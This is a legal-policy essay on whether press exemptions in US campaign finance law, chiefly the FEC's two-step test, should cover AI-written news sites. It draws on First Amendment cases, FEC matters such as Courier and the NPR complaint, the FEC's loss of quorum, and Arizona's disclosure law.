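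*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) overruled *Austin*. A nonprofit corporation wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries, and the Court held that Congress couldn't prohibit corporations from spending independently on elections. The majority objected to allowing some speakers to speak but not others based on their identity. It also said the Court had "consistently rejected" the idea that the institutional press has any constitutional privilege beyond other speakers. That sentence came from Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in *Austin*, and it is hard to reconcile with Burger's remark that the question was open. Since no newspaper in *Citizens United* was asking for an extra right, supporters of the institution reading can call the sentence dicta, meaning commentary that doesn't bind later courts, though a litigant would take a risk by relying on that distinction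 today.

The Supreme Court has never held that the press clause gives news organisations a right that other speakers lack, or that the Constitution requires a press exemption in election law. It also has not decided whether text written by a language model is speech.

Journalists may have more rights in practice than official doctrine recognizes. The law professor Lauren Gailey, in *What Is "the Press"?*, argues that the Court gives the press special rights in areas such as jail access, newsroom searches and defamation, while denying that it does so. In *Houchins*, for example, Stewart supplied the deciding vote and would have let reporters bring cameras into a jail that the public had to tour without them. Gailey's examples make the doctrine look less consistent than the majority in *Citizens United* claimed, but they give legislators little guidance about which exemptions the Constitution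 requires.

*Citizens United* struck down the ban on independent corporate spending in elections but upheld the duties to report the spending and name the payer. Those duties apply to other corporations, so under the technology reading of the press clause a newspaper has no obvious constitutional claim to escape them, and its exemption comes from Congress. Congress couldn't limit the exemption to newspapers that support the president. It could probably require publishers to identify who controls the publication as a condition of the exemption, unless a court read the press clause as giving the press separate protection or found the condition too great a burden on speech.

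### The danger of letting officials decide

Burger's concurrence contains the best-known objection to the institution reading. He wrote that deciding which publishers belong to the press is "reminiscent of the abhorred licensing system of Tudor and Stuart England", under which printers needed official permission. Officials would have to sort publishers by what they published, how often or how fervently they published it, or who owned the equipment. He pointed out that one of the Court's most important press cases, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), involved a paper that had published only nine issues.

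The comparison to licensing is strongest where a refusal stops someone from publishing, as it did in Lovell's case. A site that fails to qualify for a disclosure exemption can still publish everything if it reports its spending and says who paid. That is a real burden, especially for a small outlet with confidential funders, but the site doesn't need permission to publish. Courts also regularly distinguish press from non-press because shield laws, the statutes that protect journalists' sources, require it.

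Even so, recent events suggest the worry is still current. In October 2025 the US Defense Department adopted a policy that critics alleged let officials revoke reporters' Pentagon credentials for lawful newsgathering. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *New York Times v. Department of Defense* recounts the lawsuit that followed, including the claim that the department gave new credentials to friendly outlets it praised as "willing to serve". The Free Speech Center's *New York Times v. Department of Defense* reports that the new credential holders included the chief executive of a pillow company, who had promised to make the administration "proud". On March 20, 2026, Judge Paul Friedman ruled for the Times, finding among other things that the rules were too vague. By October the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026) was publicising another suit, *Roth v. Trump*, over the White House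 press corps.

Friedman could rule against the policy without defining the press, because vague rules are a problem no matter whom they cover. A legislature that wants to keep an exemption has the same reason to write criteria that leave officials little to interpret. Automation makes such criteria harder to write. If a rule withheld the exemption from sites without "meaningful" human review, an official could use it to demand drafts, prompts and editing logs from any newsroom the official disliked. Newsrooms would also have a reason to keep fewer records.

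### How lower courts deal with bloggers

Lower courts have had to classify online publishers for decades, usually because somebody wanted to identify a source. The federal appeals court in *In re Madden* (1998) applied a functional test, under which people could claim the reporter's privilege only if they were doing investigative reporting, were gathering news, and had intended from the start to pass the news on to the public. Mark Madden, who recorded commentaries for a professional wrestling company's telephone hotline, failed the test because the company supplied the information and his job was to entertain and promote. A website that turns a campaign's press releases into articles might fail for similar reasons, whether or not it uses AI.

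In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple tried to find out who had leaked plans for an unreleased product to two websites. It argued that the sites merely copied its confidential material and weren't engaged in legitimate journalism. A California appeals court declined to decide what counts as legitimate journalism, and said that choosing to publish a document unaltered was itself an editorial judgment. It protected the sites' sources because the operators gathered news and published it deliberately, much as a newspaper would. The court distinguished them from a casual visitor who posts something in an open forum.

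*Too Much Media v. Hale* (2011) concerned Shellee Hale, who had posted accusations against a software company on a message board and said she was investigating the pornography industry. New Jersey's highest court refused to require press credentials or professional note-taking, but it still denied Hale protection. The state's shield law required a connection to news media similar to newspapers, magazines or broadcasters, and the court thought a message board too different. Because the test considered format as well as function, an AI-written site that looks like a newspaper might have an easier time with the format part than Hale did.

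Whether someone counts as news media can also depend on having a legal entity. Gailey describes *Green v. Pierce County* (2021), in which Washington's highest court refused to apply a public-records rule for the news media to a YouTuber with 6,000 followers. The court read the statute to require "a legal identity separate from the individual" and genuine newsgathering. The first requirement would exclude a human reporter working alone without a company, but the owner of a network of automated sites could easily meet it because forming a company is cheap.

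The federal appeals court in *Obsidian Finance v. Cox* (2014) instead dropped the classification altogether. Crystal Cox, a blogger, had accused a bankruptcy trustee of fraud, and the trial judge denied her the constitutional protections of a media defendant because she showed no sign of journalistic training, affiliation or practice. Volokh represented her on appeal, and she won a new trial. The court held that the First Amendment rules on fault in defamation cases don't depend on whether the defendant is a trained journalist, checks both sides of a story or does more than assemble other people's writing. By that reasoning, a publisher would not lose the protection of those rules just because software wrote the post.

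*Hale* and *Green* depended on state statutes, *O'Grady* on a state statute and constitutional law, and *Cox* on the First Amendment alone, so legislatures can change some of the tests without waiting for the Supreme Court. Automation also casts doubt on an assumption behind the function tests, that a person gathers the news and a judge can examine that person's intentions. Under *Madden*, a court would have to decide whether an operator who tells a program to "cover local politics" intends to gather news or has only ordered some content.

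### Whose right is AI-written text?

If a state made it a crime to publish AI-written articles about candidates, the publisher, the readers or perhaps even the software might seem to have a right at stake. Who holds the right matters because their interests can differ.

The publisher has the best claim. Lovell hadn't written the tracts she handed out, and the city argued that distributing other people's printed matter involved no right of free speech. The Court replied that the freedom to circulate is as essential as the freedom to publish. *Tornillo* then protected a newspaper's choice of what to print. Together, the two cases suggest that an editor who reads and runs an AI draft exercises the same freedom as one who reads and runs a wire-service report, because the decision to publish matters more than the source of the words.

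Anika Collier Navaroli warns in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (2026) that if AI output isn't speech, journalists who use it may lose protection against demands for their sources, prompts and unpublished drafts. One argument that it isn't speech relies on "speech certainty", the idea that speakers must know what they have said when they say it. A chatbot's operator usually doesn't know what the chatbot has said. But an editor who has read an article before publishing it knows what it says, so this argument shouldn't remove protection from the published version, even if it does from the chatbot's raw output. Navaroli's concern about prompts and drafts is harder to answer, because protection even for journalists' own notes has been uncertain since *Branzburg*.

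An operator who doesn't read what its system publishes has a weaker case. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws on social media, the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses something when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, but asked in a concurrence whether a human being with First Amendment rights would still have made the choice if a platform's owners let an AI tool decide what was "hateful" and remove it. She left the question open, and it applies at least as well to writing articles as to removing posts. Someone who instructs a program to support a tax cut has chosen a message, even without reading the result, while someone who asks for whatever will attract clicks has chosen very little.

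Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes an August ruling from San Jose. According to the article, the court protected platforms when they block speech but not when they recommend it. If that distinction survives appeal, a chatbot or feed that chooses which articles to show each user might get less protection than the site that published them.

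*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known case on whether AI output is itself speech. A mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had become attached to a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case. *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (Brittain, 2025) reports that she found the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM" are speech. The Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", which left room for a different answer later.

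The parties in *Garcia* settled, so the case will produce no further ruling. The free-speech organisation FIRE had argued that the order broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis cursory. The order gives both sides some support, but it was an early ruling by one trial judge on a private conversation, and it has limited bearing on an article that a company publishes to everyone under its own name.

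The same order gave some weight to the audience. Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* reports that Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech". The Supreme Court had already relied on recipients' rights in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. *Bellotti* also rested partly on the public's interest. Martin Shapiro explains in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* that the First Amendment may protect a willing speaker less for the speaker's own sake than because society benefits from more information.

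An audience's right would stop the government from dictating what chatbots may discuss, even if nobody can identify a human author. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gives the example of a rule allowing chatbots to recognise only two genders. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, similarly argues that treating AI output as speech is better than letting the government decide what output is allowed. That seems right for censorship, and the argument doesn't depend on software having opinions.

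But the audience's right is a poor basis for a disclosure exemption. Readers of the Kalamazoo Beacon have an interest in reading its 16 stories about one candidate, and also in knowing who paid for them. *Citizens United* upheld disclosure requirements partly because they help voters judge what they hear. *The Majoritarian Press Clause* bases an independent press right on the public's need for information and for scrutiny of government. A site would have difficulty using that reasoning to justify hiding its funder from voters.

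Software is the least likely holder of the right. Scholars have begun to ask whether the press clause could protect an AI publisher purely as a nonhuman entity that gathers and communicates information. Navaroli noted in July 2026 that US courts had given no definitive answer on AI speech of any kind. A suit over a shooting at Florida State University may produce one. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, contends that the First Amendment can't shield OpenAI from liability for ChatGPT's alleged part in planning it.

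Courts can hold the owner of software responsible without giving the software rights. In June 2026 a German court found Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries, even though the court regarded the text as the product of an algorithm and not as anyone's "acquired conviction". At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that some of what AI developers do is expressive and some isn't. Applying her view to news would mean asking what the operator decided.

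### A definition based on effort

Gailey proposes that people act as press when they invest significant resources to generate a message about an issue of public concern that is reasonably calculated to reach a mass audience. The definition is meant to avoid both restricting the press to a closed profession and making the right so broad that it means nothing. People need no credentials to qualify, and they can be press for one project and not for the next. "Significant resources" can mean time and effort as well as money, so a pamphleteer with no budget can qualify. Gailey leaves courts to decide the amounts case by case.

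The resources requirement is the hardest to apply to automated news. Drew Chapin, creator of the South Florida Standard, needed only 15 minutes to set up a "local news" site, which hardly looks like a significant investment. But suppose a better-funded operator spends $50,000 on a system that publishes 100,000 articles in a year. That is a substantial investment for the business as a whole, but only 50 cents per article. Gailey's wording refers to resources spent on "a message", which favours counting by the article, though by that measure a human blogger's quick but important post could fail as well.

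The requirement can also penalise efficiency. If Justin Evans of South Shore News uses AI to write up a meeting in a tenth of the time, he has invested less in the article, though residents may learn just as much from it. A political operation that pays consultants to do the same work by hand would have a stronger claim.

Gailey expects the requirement of public concern to help screen out AI slop. The requirement might exclude invented celebrity recipes, but it won't exclude automated election coverage, because an article about a candidate for Congress concerns the public regardless of who or what wrote it.

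The audience requirement is somewhat more useful. Gailey wants publishers to aim for a mass audience and to have a realistic chance of reaching one, which many content farms don't. However, publishers needn't already have a following and may buy an audience through advertising. A site designed to get its claims into ChatGPT's answers could also argue that it has a realistic chance of reaching a large audience. It is less clear how a court should treat the chatbot itself, which may write for millions of people but gives each a different text.

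So a well-funded influence operation could meet all of Gailey's requirements while a careful local editor struggled with one of them. Gailey accepts that the definition will cover many people and organisations unlike traditional media. That may be tolerable when the benefit is protection from a newsroom search, but much less so when it is permission to hide who paid for campaign material. A court could reduce the problem by counting only the effort people spend finding things out and checking them, which Gailey's open wording would allow. Fifteen minutes of prompting would then fail, while the hours an editor spends comparing an AI draft with a recording of the meeting would count if the editor could prove them.

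## The federal election exemption and its two-step test

Congress added the federal press exemption to the Federal Election Campaign Act in 1974, in the amendments that also created the FEC. It exempts the cost of "any news story, commentary, or editorial" distributed through a broadcasting station, newspaper, magazine "or other periodical publication" (52 U.S.C. 30101(9)(B)(i)). The only express exception is for facilities "owned or controlled by any political party, political committee, or candidate". The statute doesn't mention authors, editors or newsrooms, so its wording doesn't exclude a story that software wrote.

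### What a publisher escapes

The statute exempts press costs by excluding them from its definition of an "expenditure", which is money spent to influence a federal election. One FEC regulation (11 CFR 100.132) repeats this exemption for expenditures, and another (11 CFR 100.73) extends it to "contributions", which the statutory exemption doesn't mention. Both regulations explicitly list websites and other electronic publications, so an online outlet doesn't have to argue that it resembles a magazine.

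Most federal campaign finance duties depend on whether money counts as a contribution or an expenditure. A publisher whose costs are neither is free of the disclaimer, disclosure and reporting rules, as agency lawyers explained in the FEC's *Enforcement Priority System Dismissal Report* on a complaint against NPR. The exemption also keeps publishers from becoming political committees. An organisation generally has to register as one if it raises or spends more than $1,000 a year on federal elections and its major purpose is to elect candidates. It must then name its larger donors and account for its spending. Exempt press costs don't count towards the $1,000.

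The rules on contributions can matter even more, because reporting a banned contribution doesn't make it legal. Suppose a company spends $20,000 in October on Facebook ads for its own articles praising a House candidate, after the candidate's staff suggested the subjects. If the exemption applies, the company has nothing to report; otherwise, it has probably made an illegal $20,000 contribution. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates, but that case concerned parties, so the company still needs the exemption.

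### How the courts built the test

The statute doesn't define the press, and the FEC took much of its test from two federal trial courts that ruled in 1981. In *Reader's Digest Association v. FEC*, the magazine had sent television stations a filmed re-enactment of Senator Edward Kennedy's fatal car accident at Chappaquiddick to publicise an article about it. Kennedy was then running for president, and the FEC began to investigate whether the magazine had illegally spent money to influence the election. The court held that the FEC first had to decide whether the exemption applied. It could ask whether a party, political committee or candidate owned or controlled the magazine, and whether distributing the film was part of the magazine's "legitimate press function". It could investigate the rest of the complaint only if the exemption did not apply.

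*FEC v. Phillips Publishing* applied the same reasoning to a newsletter publisher whose letter to potential subscribers attacked Kennedy. The letter was also exempt because looking for subscribers is a normal part of publishing.

The *Reader's Digest* court also said the exemption would not apply if a partisan newspaper hired "an army of incognito ..." on Election Day and sent sound trucks through the streets to denounce a candidate. The newspaper would be using its own staff and money, but not to publish or sell newspapers.

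The FEC now applies the test in two steps:

1. It asks whether the organisation is a press entity, meaning one that regularly produces news stories, commentary or editorials.
2. It asks whether a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the organisation, and whether the disputed activity was a legitimate press function.

To decide whether something was a legitimate press function, the FEC considers whether the material was available to the general public and whether it was comparable in form to what the organisation ordinarily publishes. The comparison of form comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *FEC v. Massachusetts Citizens for Life* (1986), often called *MCFL*. An anti-abortion group with a small newsletter had printed more than 100,000 copies of a "special edition" that told readers which candidates shared its views. The Court refused to treat the special edition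 as an issue of the newsletter. Different people had produced it, it went to a far larger audience, and it didn't carry the newsletter's masthead. (The group still won, because the Court found that the ban on its spending violated the First Amendment.)

In *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), the Court added that the exemption doesn't give media companies "carte blanche" to ignore campaign finance law. This confirmed that the exemption has limits but didn't change them.

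### Almost everyone is a press entity

The FEC's *First General Counsel's Report* on Courier Newsroom, a group of progressive news sites, notes in a footnote that the FEC had apparently never found that an organisation was not a press entity. When the FEC refused the exemption, it was because of the activity in dispute. No single fact decides whether an organisation qualifies, and the FEC doesn't consider the organisation's political views.

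Courier was a difficult case even by this generous standard. Acronym, a political nonprofit, was its majority owner, and Tara McGowan was chief executive of both. In a 2019 memo, McGowan proposed news sites in seven states she had chosen for their political importance, and predicted a direct impact on the 2020 elections. Courier replied that the memo described a different venture that never launched. The lawyers were unconvinced because Courier's sites matched the plan, and they thought Courier might well exist to elect Democrats.

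They still recommended dismissing the complaint, because the FEC looks at what an organisation regularly does, "not why it does it". Courier hired reporters from established outlets and covered subjects other than elections. In March 2022 the commissioners voted unanimously to dismiss the complaint.

An AI-written site would have to show that it regularly publishes news or commentary, which software makes easy. Unlike Courier, it couldn't show that it had a staff of experienced reporters. But Fired Up, which planned up to 15 state sites, had no paid employees when the FEC accepted it in 2005, and it mostly published commentary on other sites' articles, along with quotations and summaries. According to the FEC, Roy Temple, one of the founders, supplied most of the material and had the final say over it. A language model could now do most of Temple's writing, but the FEC would still have to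 decide whether the model could also replace his editorial control.

Courier's range of subjects counted in its favour, so a site like the Kalamazoo Beacon, with 16 stories about a single candidate, would have more trouble qualifying for the exemption. But in 2008 the FEC accepted that Melothé qualified, though it was a planned internet television station that would probably feature and support only Democratic candidates. The Beacon's operator could also use software to add stories about road repairs and high-school football, which would make the site look more like Courier without changing its purpose.

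The requirement of regular publication once limited who could claim the exemption. In 2004 the FEC refused it to Citizens United, the nonprofit from the later Supreme Court case, for a documentary, because the organisation didn't regularly produce documentaries or pay to broadcast them. By 2010 the FEC accepted its films. Building that kind of record used to take several years and a production budget. An AI system can produce an archive of articles before its operator has registered a company, so the requirement now has little practical effect on text.

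Some commissioners want to drop the press-entity step. *Statement of Reasons of Commissioner Sean J. Cooksey*, from April 2022, explains why Cooksey voted to dismiss the Courier complaint but disliked the test. He argued that the First Amendment protects everyone who publishes, not just professional journalists, relying partly on Burger's comparison with licensing. He also thought the step was unworkable because past commissioners had considered a publication's binding, schedule and sources of revenue, none of which the statute mentions.

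Cooksey would ask only who controls the publisher and whether the activity is a legitimate press function, and he would protect publishing "regularly or sporadically". He would also interpret press activity broadly, and had already argued that the exemption covers Twitter's decisions about which posts to remove. His criticism of the current step is fair, since a test that nobody fails does little except create uncertainty. But without that step, an AI-written site that appeared a week before an election and vanished a week later could claim the exemption.

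### Who owns or controls the site

The ownership condition comes closest to an accountability test, but it disqualifies a publication only for ownership or control by a party, a political committee or a candidate. Acronym was none of these, at least legally, so its control of Courier didn't disqualify the publication. A public-relations firm, a wealthy donor or an advocacy group could likewise own an AI-written site without affecting the exemption. If a Republican public-relations firm does run The Wire by Acutus, as Johnston's evidence suggested, that alone wouldn't disqualify the site.

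The operator of an AI-written site would therefore need to show only that nobody on the list owns or controls it. Often the operator wouldn't need to show even that, because the complainant has to supply the first facts. The FEC can open a full investigation only if at least four commissioners find "reason to believe" that someone may have broken the law. NPR's reporters couldn't find out who runs the Beacon, and an ordinary voter is unlikely to do better. So a site that hides its owner is harder to challenge than one that names a campaign as its owner, even though the law is largely about disclosure.

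The federal condition uses only ownership, regardless of who reads the articles before publication. A candidate can own the site without ever looking at it. Checking every word doesn't necessarily give a campaign volunteer control of the site.

Candidates who own news organisations can still get a narrower exemption. It covers a genuine news account in a publication of general circulation if the publication gives "reasonably equal coverage" to opposing candidates. Under this rule, the FEC exempted the news stories in Andy Mayberry's Arkansas newspaper but not his columns.

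Bloomberg News raised the same issue when its owner, Michael Bloomberg, ran for president in the 2020 election. The FEC found no reason to believe that the company had broken the law. The *Supplemental Statement of Reasons of Commissioner Allen J. Dickerson*, issued in March 2023, agreed with the result but objected to the rule. Dickerson argued that no objective test exists for identifying genuine news reporting or for separating news from commentary, so commissioners rely on their own views of particular publications.

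Automation strengthens Dickerson's objection. A candidate who owned an AI-written site could have the software produce one story about an opponent for every story about the candidate. The number of stories would be equal, but they could still differ in tone, prominence or choice of facts. To detect this, commissioners would have to read the articles and judge their fairness, the kind of decision Dickerson wants to keep away from them.

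### What counts as ordinary publishing

The comparison of form in *MCFL* would probably be the easiest part of the test for an AI-written site to pass. The FEC considers whether the organisation produced the disputed material in the same way as its other material, with the same people, review and distribution. The special edition failed because the group had assembled a separate team for it. An AI-written site can use the same model, template and publishing schedule for a story about a Senate candidate as for one about a bake sale, and its review process is also the same if nobody reviews either story.

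The comparison is also partly circular because it uses the organisation's usual output as the standard. It can show that a publisher has departed from its routine, as when a newspaper suddenly mails out a campaign leaflet, but not whether the routine itself is campaigning. A site that praises one party's candidates every day can cite that habit as proof that another such article is ordinary.

Courier shows how broadly the FEC's lawyers were willing to read the exemption. In April 2020 it published an article about Representative Max Rose that repeated a press release from the day before almost word for word. It then paid between $9,000 and $10,500 to promote the article on Facebook, and 99% of the people who saw the promotion were in New York, Rose's state. Courier spent more on an article about Hiral Tipirneni, a House candidate in Arizona, which discussed her platform, linked to her campaign's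 website and mentioned an ethics investigation of her opponent. Almost all the articles that Courier promoted during the 2020 campaign were about the election, and the overwhelming majority named a Democratic federal candidate or an opponent.

The lawyers noticed this pattern and still considered it a legitimate press function. Anyone could read the articles, and nothing suggested that Courier had produced the political ones differently from the rest. Courier said it had to advertise because local journalism no longer paid for itself, and newspapers have long advertised. If the FEC followed the same reasoning, the operator of an AI-written site could feed a campaign's press releases into a language model, publish the results and pay Facebook to show them to selected voters. The model's articles might even resemble their source material less than Courier's did.

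At this stage, the exemption covers a press entity's press activity but not its campaign activity, as the FEC said in a 2011 opinion about the comedian Stephen Colbert. Colbert was planning to form a political committee and talk about it on his television show. The exemption covered what the broadcaster showed on the programme, but not the cost of making advertisements that the committee would run elsewhere or of administering the committee.

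An AI-written site could cross a similar line if its operator also ran hundreds of fake social media accounts to spread attacks on a candidate, much like the incognito distributors in *Reader's Digest*. Printing a leaflet would be risky for the reasons in *MCFL* if the site had never produced one before. An operator could avoid both problems by keeping the political material on the site and buying ordinary advertisements for the site.

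### Which automated activities the FEC has already accepted

The FEC's *AO 2016-01* (2016) comes closest to a ruling on automated news. Ethiq, a company with a website and an app, wanted to use an algorithm to choose political news for each user based on the user's opinions. The FEC decided that this personalisation didn't change the journalistic nature of the material. But Ethiq also planned to employ journalists and keep editorial control, and it promised not to work with or support candidates.

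The FEC's last opinion on the exemption before it lost its quorum, in April 2025, was about the Government Accountability Institute (GAI), a nonprofit that investigates corruption. The exemption covers GAI's books, documentaries, podcasts, social media posts and appearances in other outlets, according to the summary in *AO 2025-04* (Berg, 2025). Fewer than four commissioners agreed on any explanation for this result, so the opinion is a helpful precedent for organisations like GAI but offers little guidance to those that work differently.

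| Matter | What the FEC accepted | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Fired Up (2005) | Sites that mostly commented on and summarised other outlets' articles | One founder supplied most of the content and had final editorial control |
| Ethiq (2016) | An algorithm that gave each user different news | Journalists produced the original articles, and the company kept editorial control |
| Courier (2022) | Articles close to campaign material, and paid promotion to selected voters | Courier hired experienced reporters |
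| GAI (2025) | Books, podcasts and posts from a nonprofit | Researchers, writers, editors and fact-checkers worked on the material |

These matters separately cover much of what an AI-written site does. The FEC has accepted summaries of other people's reporting, selection by software, targeted promotion and, as Cooksey notes, even "Candidate Supplied Content" on satellite radio. It has not ruled on stories written by software, and it has been unable to issue any advisory opinion since it lost its quorum in spring 2025.

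An operator could still try to rely on the existing opinions. Federal law protects people who follow an advisory opinion in good faith, even if someone else requested it, as long as their own activity is the same in every material respect. The dispute would be about whether human editorial control is material. The FEC mentioned it in both Fired Up and Ethiq, which suggests it mattered. But the statute doesn't require it, and the FEC has often said that no one fact is decisive. An operator who reads and approves each article would have a good case, while one who reads nothing would have a weaker case but probably still a better than even chance, given the FEC's record.

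Chatbots are harder to fit into these precedents. Ethiq's algorithm selected articles that journalists had already written, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer for each person. The service may be open to everyone, but perhaps only one person will see a given answer. The FEC could emphasise public access to the service if it wanted to protect chatbots, or the privacy of the text if it didn't. A chatbot's answer also isn't obviously a "news story" in a "periodical publication", and *AO 2016-01* doesn't settle the question.

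In the Courier report, the FEC's lawyers wrote that the agency must adapt to changes in technology and behaviour, and that it could choose to consider an organisation's electoral purpose. They also warned that considering purpose would conflict with past practice and have far-reaching consequences. Complaints against two large news organisations illustrate some of the possible consequences.

### Complaints against NPR and the Washington Post

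In October 2024 the United States Justice Foundation, a conservative legal group, and its allies complained to the FEC that NPR's coverage of the presidential race amounted to illegal contributions to Joe Biden and then Kamala Harris. They argued that NPR was too biased to be a genuine news organisation, and that the Democratic Party controlled it through donors and volunteers on its board. NPR answered that no party, committee or candidate owned any part of it.

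The FEC's lawyers dealt with the complaint in four pages. They rated it a low priority and found that the exemption appeared to apply, since an outlet doesn't lose it by being biased. According to the FEC (2025), the commissioners voted 4–0 on February 24, 2025, to dismiss the complaint. On the same day, they dismissed complaints of media bias against the Washington Post.

Two Republican commissioners, Trainor and Dickerson, wanted a broader explanation. In their April 2025 *Statement of Reasons*, they argued that NPR and the Post share these freedoms with everyone the Constitution protects, rather than having them because they are "legitimate press entities." If registration and reporting would be too great a burden for the Post, they reasoned, the burden must be worse for ordinary people. They hoped that all Americans would eventually get the benefits of the exemption.

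The two commissioners' argument is appealingly simple and would spare officials from deciding who counts as press, but it would largely abolish the disclosure rules, since a political action committee's flyer would be treated the same as a newspaper editorial. The Supreme Court has upheld disclosure requirements, including in *Citizens United*, so the commissioners were describing what they wanted the law to become.

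The complainants weren't satisfied either. Jim Lacy, the foundation's president, told the news site NOTUS that the case would continue and would focus on "the discovery tools the process offers" (*FEC Unanimously Dismisses Conservative Complaint Against NPR*). Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. NPR's lawyers had already warned that further inquiry would intrude on its First Amendment rights.

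Lacy and the others sued the FEC in June 2025. In the United States Justice Foundation's *Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), they ask the court to declare the dismissal unlawful and order the agency to act accordingly. Much of their evidence comes from Uri Berliner, a former NPR journalist who counted 87 registered Democrats and no Republicans in editorial positions in Washington. They also object to NPR's limited coverage of Hunter Biden's laptop and point to a board member who had given nearly $350,000 to Democratic candidates. They complain that under the reasoning of Trainor and Dickerson, "effectively no amount of bias or entanglement" with a party could disqualify an outlet from the exemption.

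That describes the exemption's generosity reasonably well, and a critic of Courier might make the same complaint. But the plaintiffs want NPR to register and report like a political action committee. It would have to disclose its larger contributors, along with vendors, consultants and debts connected with its alleged election spending. The coverage could also count as an illegal contribution if a court found that NPR had coordinated it with a campaign. The plaintiffs allege coordination but give little detail.

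*Lacy v. FEC* shows why a test of purpose or bias would work poorly for AI-written political sites. McGowan's memo gave unusually direct evidence of purpose, but most operators won't write such a memo or will keep it private. Complainants would then try to infer purpose from what they can find, such as a board member's donations, a reporter's voter registration or a decision not to cover a story. They would find plenty of this material on a large newsroom with named staff and almost none on an anonymous site. A requirement that people control the publication would be harder to use against newsrooms in this way, provided that they could satisfy it without handing over their editors' notes.

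The court may never reach these questions. NPR asked to join the suit as a defendant in August 2025, and *National Public Radio, Inc.'s Motion for Intervention as a Defendant* (2025) records that the FEC took no position because it lacked a quorum. The court later let NPR join, and NPR asked it to dismiss the case. In a *Minute Order* (2026) on May 1, Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia put the case on hold to wait for a federal appeals court's decision in *End Citizens United PAC v. FEC*. He also doubted whether the plaintiffs had standing, meaning an injury concrete enough to let them sue. They may sue to obtain information that the law entitles them to, but not just to have the law enforced against NPR. He let them add detail about their standing, which they did three weeks later.

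The appeals court will decide whether judges can review the FEC's dismissal of a complaint when the agency relies on its discretion to set priorities. A panel had upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit over such a decision, but the full court withdrew that judgment in October 2024 and agreed to rehear the case, the FEC reports. The judges heard argument in February 2025, and Moss was still waiting for their opinion 14 months later.

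If the FEC wins, newsrooms will be safer from suits like Lacy's, but a voter whose complaint about an AI-written campaign site ended the same way would also have no remedy.

### A commission without a quorum

The FEC has six seats and needs four members to issue advisory opinions, open investigations or impose penalties. It lost its quorum in spring 2025, after two Republican commissioners resigned and President Donald Trump fired Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat. Commissioner Trainor left about five months later to run for Congress, leaving two members, both Democrats.

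*FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that more than 300 enforcement matters have piled up since. Roughly a third are close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties. The agency could still publish campaign finance reports and flag missing data, but it has lost many experienced staff. It could not have ruled on a complaint about the Beacon and its sister sites during the midterm campaign, when ChatGPT cited them.

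In February 2026 Trump nominated two Republican lawyers, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the FEC. The Senate Rules Committee advanced them on a party-line vote on December 1, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). The full Senate planned to vote on the evening of December 7, and confirmation looked likely. Earlier that day, before the vote, the political reform group Issue One welcomed the restored quorum in a press release, *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*.

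Confirmation would give the FEC exactly four members, two from each party. Advisory opinions and enforcement actions need four votes, so each would have to be unanimous. The FEC has voted unanimously in press cases before, including Courier and NPR, but those votes confirmed the existing exemption. Narrowing it for unread AI-written articles would need the votes of both new Republicans, and their party's recent commissioners wanted to widen it.

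The FEC's slow pace is another problem. Even with a quorum, it took more than 18 months to dismiss the Courier complaint, which it received two months before the 2020 election. A complaint about an AI-written site could easily take as long, and by then the operator may have closed the site and started another.

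## Election exemptions in US states, Canada, Britain and the EU

The FEC deals only with federal elections, and state law governs most of the money in campaigns for state office and ballot measures. Arizona, Canada, Britain and the EU all exempt ordinary newspaper editorials, but they use different tests. Arizona's exemption depends largely on who owns or operates the publication, Canada's on the kind of text, Britain's on the medium, and the EU's on editorial responsibility and whether an outsider paid.

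### Arizona and the Morning Mirror

Arizona voters passed the Voters' Right to Know Act in November 2022. It is meant to show voters the original source of the money behind large campaign expenditures, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Arizona's Voters' Right to Know Act to End Secret Spending in Arizona* (2022). If a company gives $40,000 to a nonprofit, which passes it to a second nonprofit that buys ads about a candidate, the second nonprofit may have to trace the money back to the company.

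The Act applies to groups that spend more than $50,000 on statewide campaigns in a two-year election cycle, or more than $25,000 on other campaigns. They must keep records of where the money came from for at least five years. Under the Arizona Legislature's *16-972. Campaign media spending; transfer records; written notice; donor opt-out*, they must also notify donors in writing and offer them a chance to opt out before using their money for campaigning.

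Arizona's press exemption, in the Arizona Legislature's *16-971. Definitions*, covers "a news story, commentary or editorial" from a broadcaster, a newspaper or magazine, or a "website or other periodical publication". It applies only if the outlet is "not owned or operated by" a party, a political action committee, a candidate, or the candidate's spouse or committee. The wording is close to that of the federal exemption, although Arizona names websites in the statute itself.

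Many AI-written sites wouldn't need this exemption, because the Act doesn't cover organisations that spend only their own "business income" (money from ordinary commercial transactions) or individuals who spend only their own money. A content farm could therefore pay for political articles with its advertising revenue, and a rich person could fund a site personally. The exemption matters more to sites funded by grants.

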